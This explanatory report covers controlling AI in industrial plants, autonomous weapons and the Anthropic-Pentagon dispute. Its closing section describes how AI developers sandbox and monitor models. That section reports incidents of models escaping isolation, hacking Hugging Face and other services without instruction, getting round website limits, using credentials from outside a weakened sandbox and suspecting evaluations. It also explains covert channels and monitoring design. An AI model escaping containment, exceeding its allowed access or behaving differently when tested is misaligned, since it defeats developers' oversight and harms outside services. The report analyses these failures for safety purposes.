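- send data out to the AI system, so that it needs no permanent way into the control network;
- record the AI's actions under an identity of its own, separate from those of people and other machines;
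- decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant returns to conventional control;
- keep operators in practice at running the equipment and at checking the AI's output against other sensors.

Letting data flow only out of the plant is an especially strong barrier for AI that only advises, because a mistaken or compromised model can then reach the equipment only through a person. It cannot work for AI that controls equipment, because the AI's commands have to get back in.

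The advice to require human approval suits some systems better than others. At Yokkaichi, a person could approve a change every 15 minutes, but that would bring back much of the work the AI was meant to remove, and Google's operators gave up approving recommendations for the same reason. Approval is impossible for plasma control. For AI that changes the control logic itself, the agencies offer the alternative of calling in a person when a safety threshold or a second sensor indicates trouble. This is closer to a human on the loop, where the system acts unless a person intervenes. It seems more realistic as a protection for fast or repetitive work, provided that the thresholds do not depend on the AI.

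Somebody also has to be watching, and Lee argues that many plants cannot see what is happening on their control networks. He says that boards and investors are pushing companies to adopt AI faster than they can test or monitor it. He also says that after an incident, many companies cannot tell whether the cause was an attack, a malfunction or a mistake. An AI system that makes its own decisions adds another possible cause. Lee also asks what a plant would do if its AI supplier went out of business overnight, which would amount to a shutdown that nobody at the plant had chosen.

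Dragos sells monitoring for such networks, so Lee has an interest in this conclusion. His main figure is that companies with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Well-monitored companies are probably better run in other ways, so monitoring may not account for the whole difference. But the underlying point is hard to dispute, because a plant without monitoring may have no record of which commands its equipment received, whereas Knight Capital's staff could at least see a position building up in an account.

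### Connection without consent

A plant may end up with AI that its owner did not choose to connect. Some suppliers now build AI into industrial devices, and CISA warns that these devices may need an internet connection to work. A company that replaces an old controller could therefore also acquire an AI system and a new route into its network. The agencies advise buyers to insist that suppliers disclose AI features, to secure the right to turn those features off, and to ask whether the device can work without the supplier's cloud.

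Intruders can also use AI tools of their own. In January 2026 an attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. According to Dragos, as reported in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment and a system for managing it, then researched ways to get in. Finding the gateway is not enough to operate a pump, but it used to take specialist knowledge.

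Obscurity has partly protected many industrial systems. One security executive told Alspach that there might be only a dozen of a given system in the world, so learning to attack one was hardly worth the trouble, but that it might now take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". The executive, who sells security services, was speaking figuratively. A former CISA official, also interviewed by Alspach, expected the larger effect to be more ordinary attacks on equipment left exposed to the internet or protected with weak passwords. If so, the usual remedies still work but are more urgent.

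In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported a laboratory test of what AI agents can do once inside a network. According to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, the models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one they went from a compromised device at the network's edge to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment. The laboratory was isolated, and the 16 minutes began after the outer defences had failed, so the result does not show how often an attack on a working plant would succeed. Booz Allen also sells protection for such systems (*Cyber-Physical Defense Operations*). Even so, a plant whose staff would take an hour to notice an intruder should not rely on being able to stop one in time.

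On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers using AI had been targeting organizations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors, since at least October. Critical infrastructure is a broad category that includes government and law enforcement, and the FBI named neither the agencies attacked nor the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The warning is good evidence that such attacks are happening, but not that anyone has used AI to seize control of a plant's machinery.

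*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organizations to respond to these attacks with automatic containment. The speed of the attacks in Booz Allen's laboratory supports that advice. It is easy to follow for an office laptop, because someone loses an hour's work if the alarm is false. But disconnecting a controller that is cooling a reactor could do more damage than the intruder, so the owner has to decide beforehand which machines software is allowed to disconnect and what will run them afterwards.

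## AI in weapons

The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Ships have carried such weapons since at least 1980, although the early ones followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The war in Ukraine has spread automation to cheap drones, mainly because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Jamming would also block an order to stop the drone, because the order would have to travel over the same link.

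### The steps of an attack

An attack on a single target, which soldiers call an engagement, has roughly six steps:

| Step | What has to happen | How far armies have automated it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an object | Almost completely |
| Identify | A person or program works out what it is and whose it is | Largely in air defence, partly elsewhere |
| Select | A person or program chooses it as a target | Fully in some air defences and some drones; elsewhere software makes suggestions |
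| Approve | A person decides to attack | Automatic modes skip this step |
| Strike | The weapon reaches the target and hits it | Guided weapons have done this since the 1940s |
| Assess | Someone checks what the weapon hit | Partly, through software that analyses images |

A human in the loop must approve every attack, while a human on the loop can only interrupt software that selects targets and fires at them on its own. If the operator is distracted, confused or out of contact, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but a supervised weapon still attacks. Some weapons have no human in either role because nobody can communicate with them after launch.

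Supervision also takes time. If a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 20 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in less than 7 seconds at 900. Within that time, the crew has to notice a mistake by the ship's defensive weapon, decide to intervene and stop it, so against the faster missile a human on the loop can do little except switch the weapon off beforehand.

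Requiring a person to approve each strike may not add much control. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew that about one name in ten was wrong. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the software in effect chose the targets, even though a person approved each strike.

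### Air defences that fire by themselves

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles seconds before they would hit a ship. It searches for and tracks objects, assesses whether they threaten the ship, and fires. The crew can require approval for each target or leave the gun in automatic mode. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of radar-reflecting material to mislead an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate was in automatic mode, wrongly identified the cloud as a target and fired. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was seriously hurt.

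Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, made fatal mistakes during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to check its tracking data against other units' data.

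The crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. There was a human in the loop, but their only information about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had followed an order to ready their launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order.

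In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and called for more operator involvement. It also explained how a well-tested system could still shoot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, creating millions of opportunities for the system to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce several errors. Automatic mode suited the mass missile attack that Patriot's designers had expected, but in 2003 nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so more caution would have carried very little risk.

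### Weapons that search for a target

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel Aerospace Industries developed one of the first, the Harpy, in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect radars. It detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list, and dives onto the source of a matching signal.

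People choose where and when the Harpy, an anti-radar weapon, searches and which radar signals are on its target list. It then finds and attacks a matching radar without anyone approving that particular target. The list is a fairly reliable guide to military targets, since few civilians operate military radars, but a weapon that only detects radar signals cannot detect a hospital beside the radar.

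The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, became famous because of a few sentences in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel wrote that the Tripoli government's forces had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" to hunt retreating fighters in 2020. It said the operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link, which it called "fire, forget and find". News reports soon described the first killing by an autonomous robot.

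The panel, however, did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. The company had an obvious reason to say so, and its earlier advertising had stressed the drone's autonomy. A remote-controlled attack looks the same from outside as an autonomous one, so nobody is likely to settle what happened without the drone's records.

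The evidence from Ukraine is much better. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. Ukrainian companies responded with terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then tracks the target between frames and steers towards it, even if the video and control links fail.

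In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported that such guidance had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The figures presumably come from the people who build and use the drones, so they may overstate the improvement, but even half the reported gain would explain why both sides want the technology.

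Terminal guidance automates only the strike, after a person has selected and approved the target. But a drone that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it has most of what it needs to search for one, and some Ukrainian drones may have done so. In October 2023 the company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had found and attacked targets without human oversight, on a small scale. As with the Kargu-2, outsiders cannot observe which setting the drones were using.

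### How jamming removes the stop command

A jammer drowns the pilot's signal in noise at the drone's receiver. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so in open country, with similar antennas:

jammer's strength ÷ pilot's strength = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

Suppose the pilot has a 1-watt transmitter and the target, 10.5 kilometres away, has a 10-watt jammer beside it. When the drone is 5 kilometres from the pilot, the jammer's signal is about eight times as strong as the pilot's. A radio that keeps changing frequency can often cope with that. When the drone is 500 metres from the target, the jammer's signal is 4,000 times as strong (10 × 20²). Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's line of sight when the drone dives low.

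The link is therefore most likely to fail during the last few hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. Its camera also gives the clearest view of the target during this time, so a pilot who still had the picture might see a child or a white flag and turn the drone away.

Designers have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link to the pilot will return home, land, destroy itself or continue. In a factory, engineers choose whichever fallback keeps the equipment safe. An army has an incentive to let the drone continue, because if it gives up whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer. Letting software finish the attack prevents this, but it also means the pilot can't call off the attack once the link fails.

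A separate stop signal would not solve the problem, since an enemy could jam that too. Anyone who captured or guessed the stop code could also disable a whole fleet. Encryption reduces that risk but does not remove it, and a commander may reasonably decide that it is safer not to have a stop code.

The remaining limits are ones that someone sets before launch, such as a boundary, a list of permitted targets or a time after which the weapon disarms itself. A small quadcopter's battery also limits its flight to perhaps half an hour, but a Harpy can stay in the air for hours.

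An army can keep control of its drones despite jamming by connecting them to their pilots with a cable. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have flown large numbers of drones that unreel a glass fibre thinner than fishing line, which carries pictures to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, and the pilot can turn the drone away until the moment of impact. But the spool is heavy, the fibre can snag or break, and most of these drones reach only about 10 to 20 kilometres. An army that wants to attack at long range, or to have one person direct fifty drones, still needs radio or software.

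The stop control can also be on board the weapon, as in the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Programs trained by machine learning flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 they fought mock dogfights against an ordinary F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the AI off, but the Air Force said they never had to during the dogfights. That is an encouraging result for the software, but the safeguard depended on a person in the cockpit, and the Air Force is now testing combat drones that have no cockpit.

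### Language models in intelligence and planning

Language models are used mainly in the early steps of an attack, to summarise intercepted messages, search reports, draft plans and suggest which targets matter most. The US military has confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, and says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That puts a human in the loop at the fourth step. As with Patriot, whether the human can catch an error depends on whether they have time and a source of information other than the model.

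US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

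Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. Anthropic also said that AI made forms of surveillance possible that the law had not anticipated. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military supply chain or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

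Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Much of the dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested at a meeting in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Having to make that call would be a problem during a missile attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the government's case more generally, arguing that a company is free to decline military business,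 but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty during operations.

Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation, accepted the military's right to make military decisions, and would help the department move to another supplier. It was refusing to sell a product for a job it thought the product would do badly. The Pentagon had the right to buy from someone else, but the courts had to decide whether it could also treat the refusal as a threat to national security.

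### Who can switch off a military model

Michael warned in his memorandum justifying the label that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence in court contradicted this. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or its contractors and then has no access to it. It cannot see what users ask, change the model or shut it down. One safeguard on the military version gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. The ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

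Anthropic best understands how Claude fails, but it therefore can neither see how the military uses the model nor switch it off. The department and its contractors can do both. They could presumably turn Claude off within minutes, but replacing it takes much longer, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

On 27 August 2026 the California court set the label aside. It found that the government had dropped its claim about secret access, had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands, and had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to Anthropic's statement that it had no kill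 switch. The judges wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves.

The two courts described different kinds of control. Anthropic cannot alter a copy of Claude that the military already runs, but it decides how the next version will behave. The department tests each version before using it, which limits what a supplier could hide in it, though testing might miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. That risk applies to every supplier of language models, so it is a weak reason to single out the one that stated its limits openly. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions.

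According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse expected the court to agree to the rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

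### The case for autonomy and the case for a ban

Officers who favour autonomous weapons argue that a crew cannot approve each shot fast enough against dozens of incoming missiles, and that a drone that needs its pilot is useless where radios are jammed. They add that an army short of people cannot assign a pilot to every drone, and that an opponent who automates first will not wait for others to catch up. The US government has also argued at the United Nations, on humanitarian grounds, that software does not panic or seek revenge, and that a weapon that recognises its target may hit fewer bystanders than an artillery shell. On this view, the existing laws of war are enough because they forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon.

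Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It objects first to machines deciding to kill people, which it calls "digital dehumanisation" because the machine reduces a person to a pattern in sensor data. It also asks who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing if the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer did not foresee the situation. Supporters of a treaty add that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to militias and criminals, and that opposing systems might escalate a crisis faster than leaders could stop it.

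In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons if their targets, area and duration of use were limited and a person supervising them could intervene and switch them off in time. A Phalanx gun on a warship could meet those conditions. The proposal would rule out a drone that hunts soldiers after losing the link to its operator, because it targets people and the operator could no longer switch it off.

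The humanitarian argument for autonomy is plausible for some weapons, but its supporters have published no wartime figures comparing the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of people. The accountability argument against autonomy is stronger for weapons that search widely than for those that finish an attack on a target somebody chose, because that person remains responsible, even if they may no longer be able to correct a mistake. Most of the practical disagreement therefore concerns weapons that look for people or that search a large area without contact with an operator, and jamming is pushing drones toward this kind of autonomy.

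### The rules at the end of 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a human in the loop. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions from an operator.

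Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an emergency. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases, such as Phalanx, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that loses its link and finishes the attack its pilot began is semi-autonomous, but one that picks a different target is autonomous and needs the review. The two drones may differ by a few lines of software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update as the Pentagon puts more AI into weapons.

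Civil laws are no substitute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems, but it does not apply to military ones.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and contains no means of checking compliance. It also sets no limit on how much of the warning and advice that reaches a leader may come from AI, and a leader with ten minutes to decide would depend on that advice as heavily as the Patriot crew did.

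Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, is not a party to the statement. It inherited a system called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 in case an attack cut the leadership off from its missiles. According to former Soviet officers, sensors and lost communications could activate Perimeter, but a small crew in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch. Perimeter's designers faced the same problem as Ukraine's drone makers, a lost connection to the weapon, and kept a person at the fourth step.

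The UN talks took place in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and a group of seven, not led by any great military power, proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*, says the talks failed just before 5 am on 21 November because of Russian objections. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

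The conference instead told states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. But a treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined, and those with the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't.

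Meanwhile, the United States is reorganising its forces around AI. In June 2026 Trump directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By 2 December the Pentagon had set deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), so the command may well be operating before the diplomats in Geneva finish.

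## How AI developers isolate models, and how well it has held

A model can cause trouble before it is sold. During training and testing, models write and run programs and use software tools on the developer's computers, sometimes before their safety training is finished. In July 2026, containment at this stage failed badly at OpenAI. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and Anthropic has removed that access from its internal evaluations, but both companies' released models still go online.

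### Five layers of protection

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The developer's system gives an agent a broken program, lets it work for an hour and scores the repair. It repeats this with thousands of programs, many of them at the same time, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Each attempt is a run, and the developer can protect a run in five ways:

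| Layer | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Runs the model's code in a space that holds only the broken program | Flaws in the sandbox software |
| Network limits | Let the code contact a few approved addresses, or none | Whatever the approved services can do |
| Restricted credentials | Give the run a key that opens one project and soon expires | Damage to that project |
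| Separation between runs | Keeps runs from reading or changing one another's work | Any equipment or service that the runs still share |
| Logs | Record commands and connections for people or software to examine | Harm that happens before anyone examines them |

The sandbox may be a container, which usually shares the core of its host computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. A virtual machine usually takes longer to start but is harder to escape.

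According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, training and filters change what an agent tends to do, while barriers limit what it can do. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the threat is a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. Barriers can also replace some human supervision. After Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox where it could work freely, permission requests fell by 84%, so users had fewer chances to approve something without thinking.

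Isolation can also make a system harder to watch. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, was built to work inside a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user selects. Business customers then asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of that activity afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

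### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, describes a difficulty that affects all such arrangements. Many customers then shared one large computer, and a customer might want to run another firm's program on confidential figures. The customer needed to be sure that the program would not pass the figures to that firm.

The program can still leak information if its messages and files are blocked. The firm has to see the bill for each use, and the program could encode a secret in the amount. It could also vary how hard it works the computer, and others using the machine might notice the change in speed. Lampson called this second kind of path a covert channel because nobody meant the computer's workload to carry messages. More generally, information can pass between two programs if one can change something the other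 can observe.

Covert channels are often slow, but a slow channel may be enough. At one bit per second, a page of English (about 3,000 bits, by the earlier estimate) takes 50 minutes to leak, and a 256-bit cryptographic key takes just over four minutes. The Pentagon's 1985 criteria for secure computers accepted channels slower than about one bit per second for most purposes, because closing them all would have cost too much.

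Lampson considered two remedies. One is total isolation, in which the program cannot call on any other program that might leak. The other is to make sure that what outsiders can observe does not depend on the secret. For instance, an operator could give each of ten programs a fixed tenth of the computer, whether or not it needs that much. If the programs use 30% of their shares on average, 70% of the computer sits idle.

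Lampson's customer worried that a dishonest programmer might deliberately leak data. In AI training, a leak can happen without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever raises the model's score. If information from another run helps a model solve its task, the model may learn to look for that information.

### Why developers left openings

A developer could give every run its own computer with no connection to anything, but most useful work needs things from outside. Repairing an ordinary program may mean downloading dozens of the packages it relies on, which are pieces of software that other people wrote and published. A research task needs web pages. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, explains that models have to practise finding information, operating websites and using tools. Without such tasks, training would no longer resemble the work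 the models will later do.

The developer also needs connections to start each run, supply its files, collect its logs and score its result. Thousands of runs usually share the services that do this, since a separate copy for each would be wasteful. Lampson's argument implies that these shared services are a risk, but for years the risk seemed small because early agents rarely looked for a way around a restriction. OpenAI reports that its previous models would stop when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer one often kept trying. Sandboxes therefore now have to withstand repeated attempts to get past them, as well as prevent accidents.

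### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced so that the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

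OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The models did not need to persuade anyone to release them, as the AI players in the AI-box games did, so a gatekeeper who was harder to persuade would not have stopped them.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that.

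Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI paused the work partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

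California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that the suit covers at least 80 incidents in which agents left their test environments, and that the state wants a court to order safeguards. If the state's count is roughly right, the attack was the worst case of a common failure.

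*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents, and OpenAI (2026) reported others at two outside organisations testing its models. In August the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised online actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in ten rounds of testing, according to 程. Several of these cases came from tests of hacking ability, often with safeguards lowered, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would do the same. They are better evidence of how well the barriers work, because the barriers were supposed to hold under those conditions.

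### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems in stages. By August it required stronger sandboxes for any code a model had written and for ordinary software that a model's output might compromise. It removed some services that runs had shared and reduced standing privileges, permissions that stay active when nobody is using them. It also arranged the network so that breaking into one part would not by itself open a path to the internet.

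The advantage of several barriers is easy to overestimate because they may not fail independently. Barriers that the same engineers built on the same software may have the same flaw, and a model that has got past one may have learned something about the next. Two barriers that each failed once in a hundred attempts would both fail once in 10,000 only if their failures were independent.

In October OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved the training of its most capable models offline. The decision came a month after a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now search and browse a stored version of the web.

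A model using a stored copy of the web cannot change a real website, and because its requests go to OpenAI's own computers, it cannot send information out in the address of a page. Some realism is lost, because stored pages go out of date and a model cannot practise booking a real train on them. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, that OpenAI will also use simulated versions of the internet, which could restore some of that realism.

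OpenAI has now in effect decided that its latest models do not meet the burden of proof for web access that the WebGPT researchers called for in 2021. It cited the present state of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), monitoring and internet security. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the ban will stay until better safeguards exist.

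OpenAI's offline training still falls short of an air gap because, as Constantin notes, people need some outside links to run and watch the tests. According to Сизов, staff at leading laboratories had insisted that offline training was practically impossible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued earlier in October that disconnecting the data centres would force researchers to work inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone. His objection still applies to an air gap, but OpenAI found a less burdensome arrangement that disconnects the models without disconnecting the staff.

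Anthropic took a similar step on 9 October, when it ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company had found that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use.

### What the new isolation costs

OpenAI wrote in August that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The clearest expense is monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. Now small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word or piece of a word it produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions.

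OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves use. For every 100 chips running the models, another 20 are needed to monitor them, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have to use a sixth of them for monitoring. The estimate does not cover all the computing in a training run, because updating the model's parameters takes a good deal more, and OpenAI says the percentage varies widely from one kind of work to another.

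Other costs were one-time. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reports. OpenAI also used hundreds of billions of tokens having its own models test the new barriers. At three-quarters of an English word per token, even 200 billion tokens would equal about 1.5 million books of 100,000 words. Work on this scale would be far too expensive for a small developer, but it is probably a minor item in OpenAI's budget. The delays probably matter more to a company racing its competitors, and OpenAI has not put a figure on them.

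### Anthropic's test in a weakened sandbox

A model leaves its sandbox only if there is an opening and the model uses it. Developers can make openings less likely by building better barriers, and they can train models not to use them. Anthropic has measured its models' tendency to use openings by weakening a sandbox and recording whether the models used credentials or files from outside it.

Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced that November, used outside resources in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The difference between the two lower figures is probably not meaningful, but the fall from 39% is unlikely to be due to chance unless there were very few scenarios.

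Whether 3.1% is low depends on how many opportunities for misuse a model gets. If runs are independent and each presents an opportunity, the chance of at least one misuse in ten runs is 99% for Mythos 5 and 27% for Mythos 5.2. Over a hundred such runs, the chance for Mythos 5.2 rises to 96%. A large developer carries out far more than a hundred runs, so it still needs these opportunities to be rare.

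The test also has limits that more scenarios would not fix. Anthropic made the openings itself, so the result does not show how well Mythos 5.2 could find an unplanned one. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, 3.1% is an underestimate. The figure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's training improved, but weaker evidence of the rate in ordinary work.

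### Isolated in development, connected after release

Since the changes of 2026, OpenAI has isolated new models most strictly at the start. A new model first runs in a sandbox with a stored copy of the web. Once it has passed a safety review, staff use it with access to the internet and company systems, according to EconoTimes. After another review, OpenAI releases it to customers, who may connect it to their email, bank or factory.

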